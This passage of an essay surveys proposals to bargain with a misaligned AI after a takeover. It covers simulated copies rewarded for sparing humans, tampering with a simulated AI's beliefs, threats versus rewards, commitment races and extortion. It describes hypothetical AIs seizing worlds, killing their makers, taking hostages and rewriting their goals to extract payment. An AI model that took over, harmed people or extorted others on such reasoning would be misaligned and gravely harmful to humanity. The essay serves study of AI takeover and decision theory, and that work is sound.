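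The commenter doubted that this arms race would be necessary, because running more copies doesn't give humans more resources to offer. However many copies they run, the share of each AI-ruled universe that they can save stays roughly proportional to their chance of winning.

Matolcsi accepts this limit and wants to trade only a small part of what it allows. If humans win in one world in a thousand, they could compensate AIs for losing about a thousandth of each universe they rule, which is 100,000 times his upper estimate of the loss from a year's delay. He also thinks that running the simulations is the easy part for an AI, and that it would still have to outbid humans for Earth.

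### Other simulators and their bids

Soares asks why the simulators should want the AI to be kind. They could just as well reward it for achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. If as many copies earned ten planets for killing people as for sparing them, the rewards would cancel out, and the AI would kill people to get the one remaining planet.

Matolcsi replies that the AI would ask who might be interested in this moment in Earth's history. The most obvious candidates are descendants of Earth, either humans with an aligned AI or a misaligned AI that won. He thinks the humans have at least as good a reason to simulate this moment as the misaligned AI does. He concludes that, if the AI is in a simulation, the chance that its simulators are friendly to humans is at least as high as the chance that humanity wins.

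Friendly simulators still have to compete with other simulators, which is very hard if the AI favors whoever runs the most copies of it. Suppose humans run a billion copies of an AI that wants only to survive, and let each copy live if it hands over its world to a successor aligned with humans. Someone else can run ten billion copies and let them live if they hand over their worlds to him instead. Both sides have a reason to keep adding copies until running them uses about as many resources as they hope to win, which leaves even the winner with very little gain.

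The commenter who made this point expected such an AI to lose everything it owned to people exploiting it in this way. In that case, humans would do better to bargain with whoever ended up with its resources. Another commenter thought an AI this easy to exploit would never manage to take over.

Such competition lowered Matolcsi's hopes for his more ambitious bargain, but he still saw some chance that the AI would think of humans before any other simulators and make its concessions to them before it heard from anyone else. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, the 2025 proposal for testing how powerful agents treat weaker ones, gives a reason this might happen. Distant updateless agents gain nothing by bribing a CDT agent unless it works out what they want, and it lacks the interest in acausal trade that would lead it to simulate them. Humans can leave a written offer on its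 home planet. They might also persuade it to become an updateless agent that trades on their behalf, so that nobody else could bribe it later.

A CDT agent that thinks it may be a simulated copy has a reason to work out what distant simulators want. If one of them is running it, its reward depends on doing what that simulator wants. The agent may read the human offer first, but it has good reason to look for better ones before committing.

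### Hiding the odds

An AI might eventually work out that humans almost never solve alignment, and conclude that nobody is left to simulate it. Matolcsi suggests that simulators prevent this by tampering with the simulated AIs, so that whenever one calculates how likely humans were to succeed, the answer comes out very low. A real AI that gets a low answer then can't trust it, because it would have got the same answer in a simulation.

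The karma test extends this tampering to logic and mathematics. The simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can give an AI false beliefs that its observations seem to confirm. If the AI notices an inconsistency, they rewind its thinking and edit it so that the AI doesn't notice the next time.

The most important target for tampering is what the author calls "Kingmaker Logic", the logical facts that determine which kinds of agent end up ruling a universe. One such fact might be that aligning a superintelligence is extremely hard. In the version closest to Matolcsi's, the simulators tamper only with the AI's proofs about how often humans lose, and they reward the AI directly for sharing with humans.

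The author expects an AI to consider this only a remote possibility, but hopes it would still spend a billionth of the universe on being kind. That share would cover a year's delay if there were no aliens, but if there were, it would fall short of Matolcsi's upper figure for the same delay.

One critic doubted that anyone would ever understand a superintelligence's mind well enough to deceive every part of it. The author replied that the AIs in these tests needn't be superintelligent, and that the simulators could wait until they had a far more capable AI of their own. The critic also thought that an AI wouldn't learn much about what is common in the universe from humans who ran the tests only to fool it, and that a civilization that had no trouble with alignment would have no reason to run them. The author answered that any side that feared losing a conflict completely might have a reason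 to.

Matolcsi's objection is harder to answer. An AI has to reason about who is simulating it and what they want, but it can't rely on that reasoning if the simulators may have tampered with logic itself. For example, it might consider "be kind to existing agents" a likely wish because it is simple to state, but longer statements might be more probable than short ones in a world where mathematics works differently. He agreed that such trades might be worth trying eventually, but saw a decent chance that they wouldn't work at all.

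In the narrower version, the AI can still trust its reasoning about everything except its makers' chances. Matolcsi thought this might work, although he wasn't sure that it made sense to talk about "humans" in a world with different logic. The AI also has to believe that the simulators tampered with nothing else. Once it accepts that they may have corrupted one proof, it has no obvious way to tell which of its other conclusions they left alone.

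### The people and AIs inside

To convince an AI that it has taken over a world, the simulators have to fill that world with people, some of whom the AI may hurt or kill. Matolcsi proposes that everyone the simulators create should eventually be glad to have existed. He would prefer the people and animals to be played by willing actors from outside, or to behave normally without experiencing anything. If the AI would notice the difference, he would make up for any suffering with a good enough afterlife. He acknowledges that some people think some harms can't be made up for.

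The fallback of using real planets is worse in this respect. Life would have to evolve there until it produced a species that could build AI, and countless animals would suffer in the process. Matolcsi says people would first have to work out how to do this ethically.

The AI itself can't be an actor, since the simulators need to see what it would really do. They also can't create only AIs without feelings, because any AI with feelings could then conclude that it was in the real world and had nothing to gain by sparing anyone. Matolcsi therefore accepts that the simulators may have to create AIs with feelings, and thinks they owe even the uncooperative ones a satisfactory life.

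Matolcsi's argument doesn't cover an AI that is constantly miserable but doesn't want to be shut down, because it wants so badly to turn the universe into paperclips. Decent simulators would never create such an AI, so if one arose in the real world, it could infer that it wasn't in a simulation run by humans and kill everyone. Matolcsi thinks this is unlikely, and he would rather accept the risk than create miserable beings to guard against it.

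These obligations also grow with the number of copies. If each world had a population like ours, a hundred million simulated takeovers would involve hundreds of quadrillions of people. The extra worlds would make no difference to an updateless AI with linear values, so they would be useful only for influencing AIs that reason in other ways. The simulators would have to decide whether that justified creating so many people.

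## Rewards compared with threats

Agents in other worlds who want an AI to spare its makers could reward it, as Matolcsi proposes, or threaten it. A threat is a commitment to make another agent worse off unless it complies, even though carrying out the threat would also leave the threatener worse off. A reward and a threat can give an AI exactly the same incentive when it chooses, but the AI may still have good reason to respond to one and ignore the other.

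Suppose a paperclipper gives up one planet by sparing its makers, and agents in another world of equal measure predict its choice perfectly. They could fill ten planets with paperclips if it spares its makers and do nothing if it kills them. Or, if their world already contains ten planets of paperclips that they would otherwise leave alone, they could destroy these if the paperclipper kills its makers and do nothing if it spares them. The table shows how many planets the paperclipper gains or loses, compared with killing its makers when nobody tries to influence it.

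| | Spares its makers | Kills its makers | Advantage of sparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Threat | −1 | −10 | 9 |

Sparing its creators leaves the AI nine planets better off under either the reward or the threat, so an AI that considers only its current choice will respond to both.

But the other agents decide what to do after working out how the AI responds. If they know that it ignores threats, they don't threaten to destroy paperclips, because that would achieve nothing. The AI then kills its makers and ends up with 0 instead of −1, a gain of one planet. If they know that it ignores rewards, they don't offer one, and it ends up with 0 instead of 9, a loss of nine planets.

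Threats are tempting because agents don't have to carry them out if they work, whereas agents whose offer of a reward works have to hand over ten planets.

### Soares's case for refusing

Soares considers an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, which it can keep at 1 once it controls the universe. Under one proposal he discusses, humans in the few worlds where they survive would run huge numbers of copies of this AI and set the reward to 0 for any copy that betrays them. The AI would then think it was probably a copy and give the humans half the universe. Soares calls this a threat because the humans would use resources to make the AI worse off in the hope of changing its behavior.

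He estimates that an AI that gives in will attract more threats and end up with many copies of itself, whose reward averages 0.5. An AI that refuses will very likely exist only once, with a reward of 1. A commenter noted that the punishment would have to be a negative reward instead of 0. This matters if the AI adds up the rewards of all its copies, because extra copies with a reward of 0 don't lower the total.

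The humans might insist that they would punish the copies even if the AI refused. Soares replies that they would have to be able to tell whether the AI gives in to threats, see that it doesn't, and still spend their resources on punishing it, knowing that this achieves nothing. Anyone who defends the threat because it might work fails this condition, since they would have no reason to carry it out against an AI that they knew would refuse. If the humans would punish the copies whatever the AI did, their sensitivity is zero, and the AI can ignore them.

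Some agents might meet the condition because of how they evolved. Soares imagines creatures that turn against the goals of anyone who didn't help them, whether or not this benefits them. He still isn't sure that an AI would give in to them. If it did, other agents could gain by becoming like them. They could remove their own ability to drop a failing threat, hide the evidence, and claim that they had always been this way. An AI that gave in to every such agent could lose most of its universe.

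Soares strongly advises against any plan that relies on threatening a superintelligence. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi agrees, mostly for moral reasons. He thinks it is wrong to set out to frustrate another agent's goals, and worse if that agent can suffer.

### Which threats an AI expects

Soares thinks an AI would refuse, and describes this as a fairly strong guess about the agents it is likely to meet. He accepts that the AI might give in if nobody it could ever meet would respond by altering their own mind to exploit it. His conclusion therefore depends on facts about other agents as well as decision theory.

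Suppose that *m* punishers would each destroy ten planets if the AI refused them, even knowing that this would achieve nothing. Another *n* agents, the opportunists, would make the same threat only if they predicted that the AI would give in. Each agent demands one planet, and the AI can't tell the two groups apart. If it gives in to everyone, it loses *m* + *n* planets. If it refuses everyone, it loses only the 10*m* planets that the punishers destroy. Refusing is therefore the better policy when there are more than nine opportunists for every punisher. With one punisher and 100 opportunists, the AI loses 101 planets by giving in and 10 by refusing. If there are only five opportunists, it still loses 10 by refusing but just 6 by giving in.

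Soares expects opportunists to be common, but nobody has observed any of these agents. An updateless AI follows the policy that looks best given its starting beliefs, so it will give in to threats if it starts out expecting enough sincere punishers.

If the AI could tell the two groups apart, it could give in only to the sincere punishers. Soares argues that if some humans really were mad enough to carry out a pointless threat, a superintelligence able to recognise their sincerity would instead use its understanding of them to manipulate them. That may be true of humans in the AI's own world, but the AI has no way to manipulate an agent in another world.

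### Commitment races

Soares's argument also assumes that the agents making threats adapt to the AI's policy, but the AI might have to adapt to theirs. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, even if someone's past malice created their options. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation.

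Two agents like this both want to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver must now swerve or crash. Threats against an AI work the same way. Suppose that the agent making the threat gains five planets if the threat succeeds and loses two if it carries the threat out, and that the AI's losses are the same as before.

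| Order of commitments | AI | Agent making the threat |
|---|---|---|
| The AI commits to refusing, and the other agent learns this before deciding whether to threaten | 0 | 0 |
| The other agent commits to the threat, and the AI learns this before choosing | −1 | 5 |
| Both commit without knowing about each other | −10 | −2 |

The order of commitments depends on which ones an agent has learned about when it makes its own, not on clock time, which agents in separate worlds don't share. An AI that studies other agents thoroughly before settling on a policy may discover a threat it would have been better off not knowing about. According to Kokotajlo, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. When distant agents are working out what an AI thinks and acting on it, the AI can't bluff, and it is under constant pressure to commit before it has thought for long.

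This haste can be disastrous. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish severely anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

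A simple case shows how much these two standards can differ. Suppose two AIs have ten planets to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first values every planet equally, and the second has no use for more than five. The Nash solution gives them five planets each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is ten planets for the first and five for the second. That fraction is two thirds, so they get 6⅔ and 3⅓. If the first AI insists on 6⅔ planets and the second insists on five, their demands total 11⅔, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

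Kokotajlo expects some readers to object that AIs would be too sensible to make such commitments. He replies that the advantage of committing early pushes them to commit before they are that sensible. Others may object that people seldom carry out devastating threats, but people also find it hard to bind themselves. He had a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked. An AI might be able to do that by editing its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against, and less worried that other powerful agents would exploit it if it showed weakness. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter even more than giving AIs the right values.

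In later discussions, some people expected a superintelligence to avoid these races because it would be smart enough to see where they lead. Others doubted this, since an agent can be very good at solving problems alone without being good at bargaining. By the time an AI can redesign how it makes decisions, it may already be caught in one.

One suggested remedy is for an AI to choose a policy that gives the other side its best result only when that side does its part in a fair outcome. The other side then gains nothing by committing to demand more, but the two sides may still disagree about what is fair, as in the example with ten planets. Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period before commitments become binding. When it ends, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this choice depend on what the others decide. The proposal's author acknowledges that this could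 start new races. It is also unclear how agents in worlds that can't signal each other would agree on when the period ended.

### What would have happened otherwise

Adding ten planets to both outcomes of the threat in the first table turns it into the reward. The threat and the reward differ only in their baseline, which is what would have happened if the other agents hadn't tried to influence the AI. The baseline is clear when the threat is to destroy paperclips that already exist. But it is much less clear for an AI that exists only because someone simulated it, because without the simulators there would be no AI to make better or worse off.

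Matolcsi's offer to an AI that only wants to survive can be seen as a reward or a threat, depending on what it is compared with. A simulated copy of the AI has a 100% chance of survival if it hands over power, 50% if it merely leaves people alone, and at most 25% if it harms them needlessly. Even a 25% chance is a gain over never existing, as Matolcsi intended, but anything below 100% is a penalty if the comparison is with simulators who let every copy live.

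The conclusion also depends on what the AI counts as survival. Suppose simulators run four copies of the AI for every original, and the original survives no matter what it does.

| | AIs that survive on average | Chance of survival for an AI that could be any of them |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs copies | 1 out of 1 | 100% |
| Simulators run copies, and the AI harms people | 2 out of 5 | 40% |
| Simulators run copies, and the AI leaves people alone | 3 out of 5 | 60% |
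| Simulators run copies, and the AI hands over power | 5 out of 5 | 100% |

If the AI wants as many of its copies as possible to survive, the offer makes it better off even if it harms people, because two survivors are better than one. If it cares only about its own chance of survival, the offer lowers that chance unless it hands over power, which only restores the 100% it would have had anyway. Soares makes a similar objection about AIs that count their experiences across copies. Such an AI would be better off if humans had never made the offer, and humans would have no reason to make it if they knew the AI would refuse. He therefore expects a sane AI to ignore the offer.

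The definition of a threat also requires the threatening agent to lose something by carrying it out. Switching off a copy saves the simulators resources. They use up resources earlier, when they run copies that they created only to influence the AI. So the offer counts as a threat only if we treat creating the copies and switching some of them off as a single act.

The comparison is reversed for a constantly miserable AI, which Matolcsi refuses to create on moral grounds. Running more copies of it makes things worse by its own standards, whatever the simulators do afterwards. Matolcsi thinks it might regard being simulated as a threat and refuse to give in.

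The same difficulty arises for a judge who punishes nobody but refuses to trade with AIs that killed their makers. Suppose a trade would gain the AI ten planets and the judge three. By refusing, the judge gives up three planets to deny the AI ten. The judge's policy is a threat if the baseline is that the two trade, but an offer of a reward for good behaviour if the baseline is that they have nothing to do with each other. In the second case, an AI that ignored the offer would miss out on a net gain of nine planets, which is the ten from trade minus the one it gives up by sparing its makers.

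Asking what a judge would do if it couldn't influence anyone may help to distinguish a threat from an ordinary refusal to trade. Some judges would still avoid an AI that killed its makers, because they expect it to cheat them too. They gain nothing by trading with it, so their refusal isn't a threat. Other judges would trade with such an AI if they didn't hope to deter others like it. An AI that refuses to give in to threats might ignore these judges, who would then either lose a profitable trade or give up their boycott. But the AI has an interest in calling every boycott a threat, and the judges have an interest in calling theirs a matter of principle. By contrast, Older Brother in Scott Alexander's story commits to destroying AIs that would not have spared his makers, which is a threat on almost any baseline.

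### Offers to harm people

Agents who want people dead can use these methods too. Suppose friendly agents offer ten planets for sparing the AI's makers, and hostile agents whose worlds have the same total measure offer twelve for killing them. The paperclipper gains a net nine planets by sparing its makers and twelve by killing them, so it kills them. The friendly agents would have to offer more than 13 to save them. If a decision theory implies that an AI should accept distant rewards, this applies to rewards for cruelty as well as kindness.

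Hostile agents could also threaten the AI, for example by committing to destroy ten planets of paperclips unless it kills its makers. If it refuses all threats, it will ignore this one. That gives people some protection, because anyone who wants them dead has to offer the AI a reward instead. But the same policy prevents friendly agents from using threats to make the AI spare people.

The payers can also be threatened. Suppose they value the lives of everyone on Earth as much as 100 planets. Another AI controls a world like ours, has no use for Earth, and would have left its people alone. It realises that the payers care about these people and commits to killing them unless it gets 90 planets. Agreeing seems worthwhile, because the payers value those lives at ten planets more than they would give up. But if other AIs predict this, they will make the same demand, and some may create people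 just to threaten to kill them. Ten such AIs would take 900 planets from the payers, and none would have had a reason to make the threat if the payers were certain to refuse.

A paperclipper that would kill its makers for their planet isn't making a threat, because it gains from killing them whether or not anyone rewards it. Refusing to reward it wouldn't stop it. One commenter on Soares's argument suggested that a misaligned AI does implicitly threaten humans, but conceded that threats are hard to define. Agents offering rewards therefore have to predict both what the AI will do and what it would have done if no such agents existed. If they reward an AI for sparing people only when it would otherwise have killed them for its own purposes, an AI gains nothing by taking hostages.

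The distinction between rewards and threats gets harder to draw as the rewards get larger. Matolcsi would consider giving a lot to an AI with horrifying goals if it promised not to pursue the worst of them. An AI that can edit its own goals might then adopt some horrifying ones to get a larger reward. Those offering the reward could base it on the goals the AI had before it knew about the offer, but they would have to reconstruct those goals accurately, and an AI trained on human writing may have known about such offers from the beginning.

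These threats are a danger even in worlds where alignment succeeds. Threatening to hurt people gives others power over an AI that cares about those people, but not over a paperclipper. Kokotajlo warns that if an AI with good values got into fights with agents with other values across the multiverse, we would wish we had built a paperclipper.

### Advice against early commitments

Matolcsi made a weaker promise than he first intended, partly because of the risk of blackmail. He came to agree with the commenter Buck that nobody should commit directly to such a scheme yet. He expects that people will eventually work out how to deal with blackmail, but thinks they should avoid strong promises of specific actions until then.

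A firm promise of rewards for sparing human lives would give an extortionist a fixed policy to exploit. It could also commit people to a plan that other agents regard as hostile. One commenter thought that deceiving young superintelligences would probably provoke retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi answered that he always offers AIs deals that are good for them and never wants to trick them into acting against their own interests. But mature superintelligences may disagree if they judge the deals against a different baseline.

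Kokotajlo had a similar change of heart. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he later wrote that he was glad he hadn't been able to bind himself to anything. Another commenter preferred a general commitment to follow whichever version of decision theory turns out to be right. This avoids locking in today's mistakes, but an AI can learn much less from it about what it will get for sparing people.

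A weaker promise can still persuade the AI if the payment is generous. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the payers will find a serious objection and pay nothing. With equal measures and accurate predictions, an offer of ten planets is still worth six, which is more than the one planet the AI gives up. But if the payers have barely enough to compensate the AI for a year's delay in a race with aliens, even a small chance that they will back out could make it refuse. A firm commitment would help most in those cases, and the payers would then have very little left to lose to extortion.

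People can study these problems without committing to anything. One participant in the later debate about commitment races thought we can safely leave fewer of these questions to future AIs than others hope, because the people who build the first powerful AIs might lock in bad decisions about commitments.
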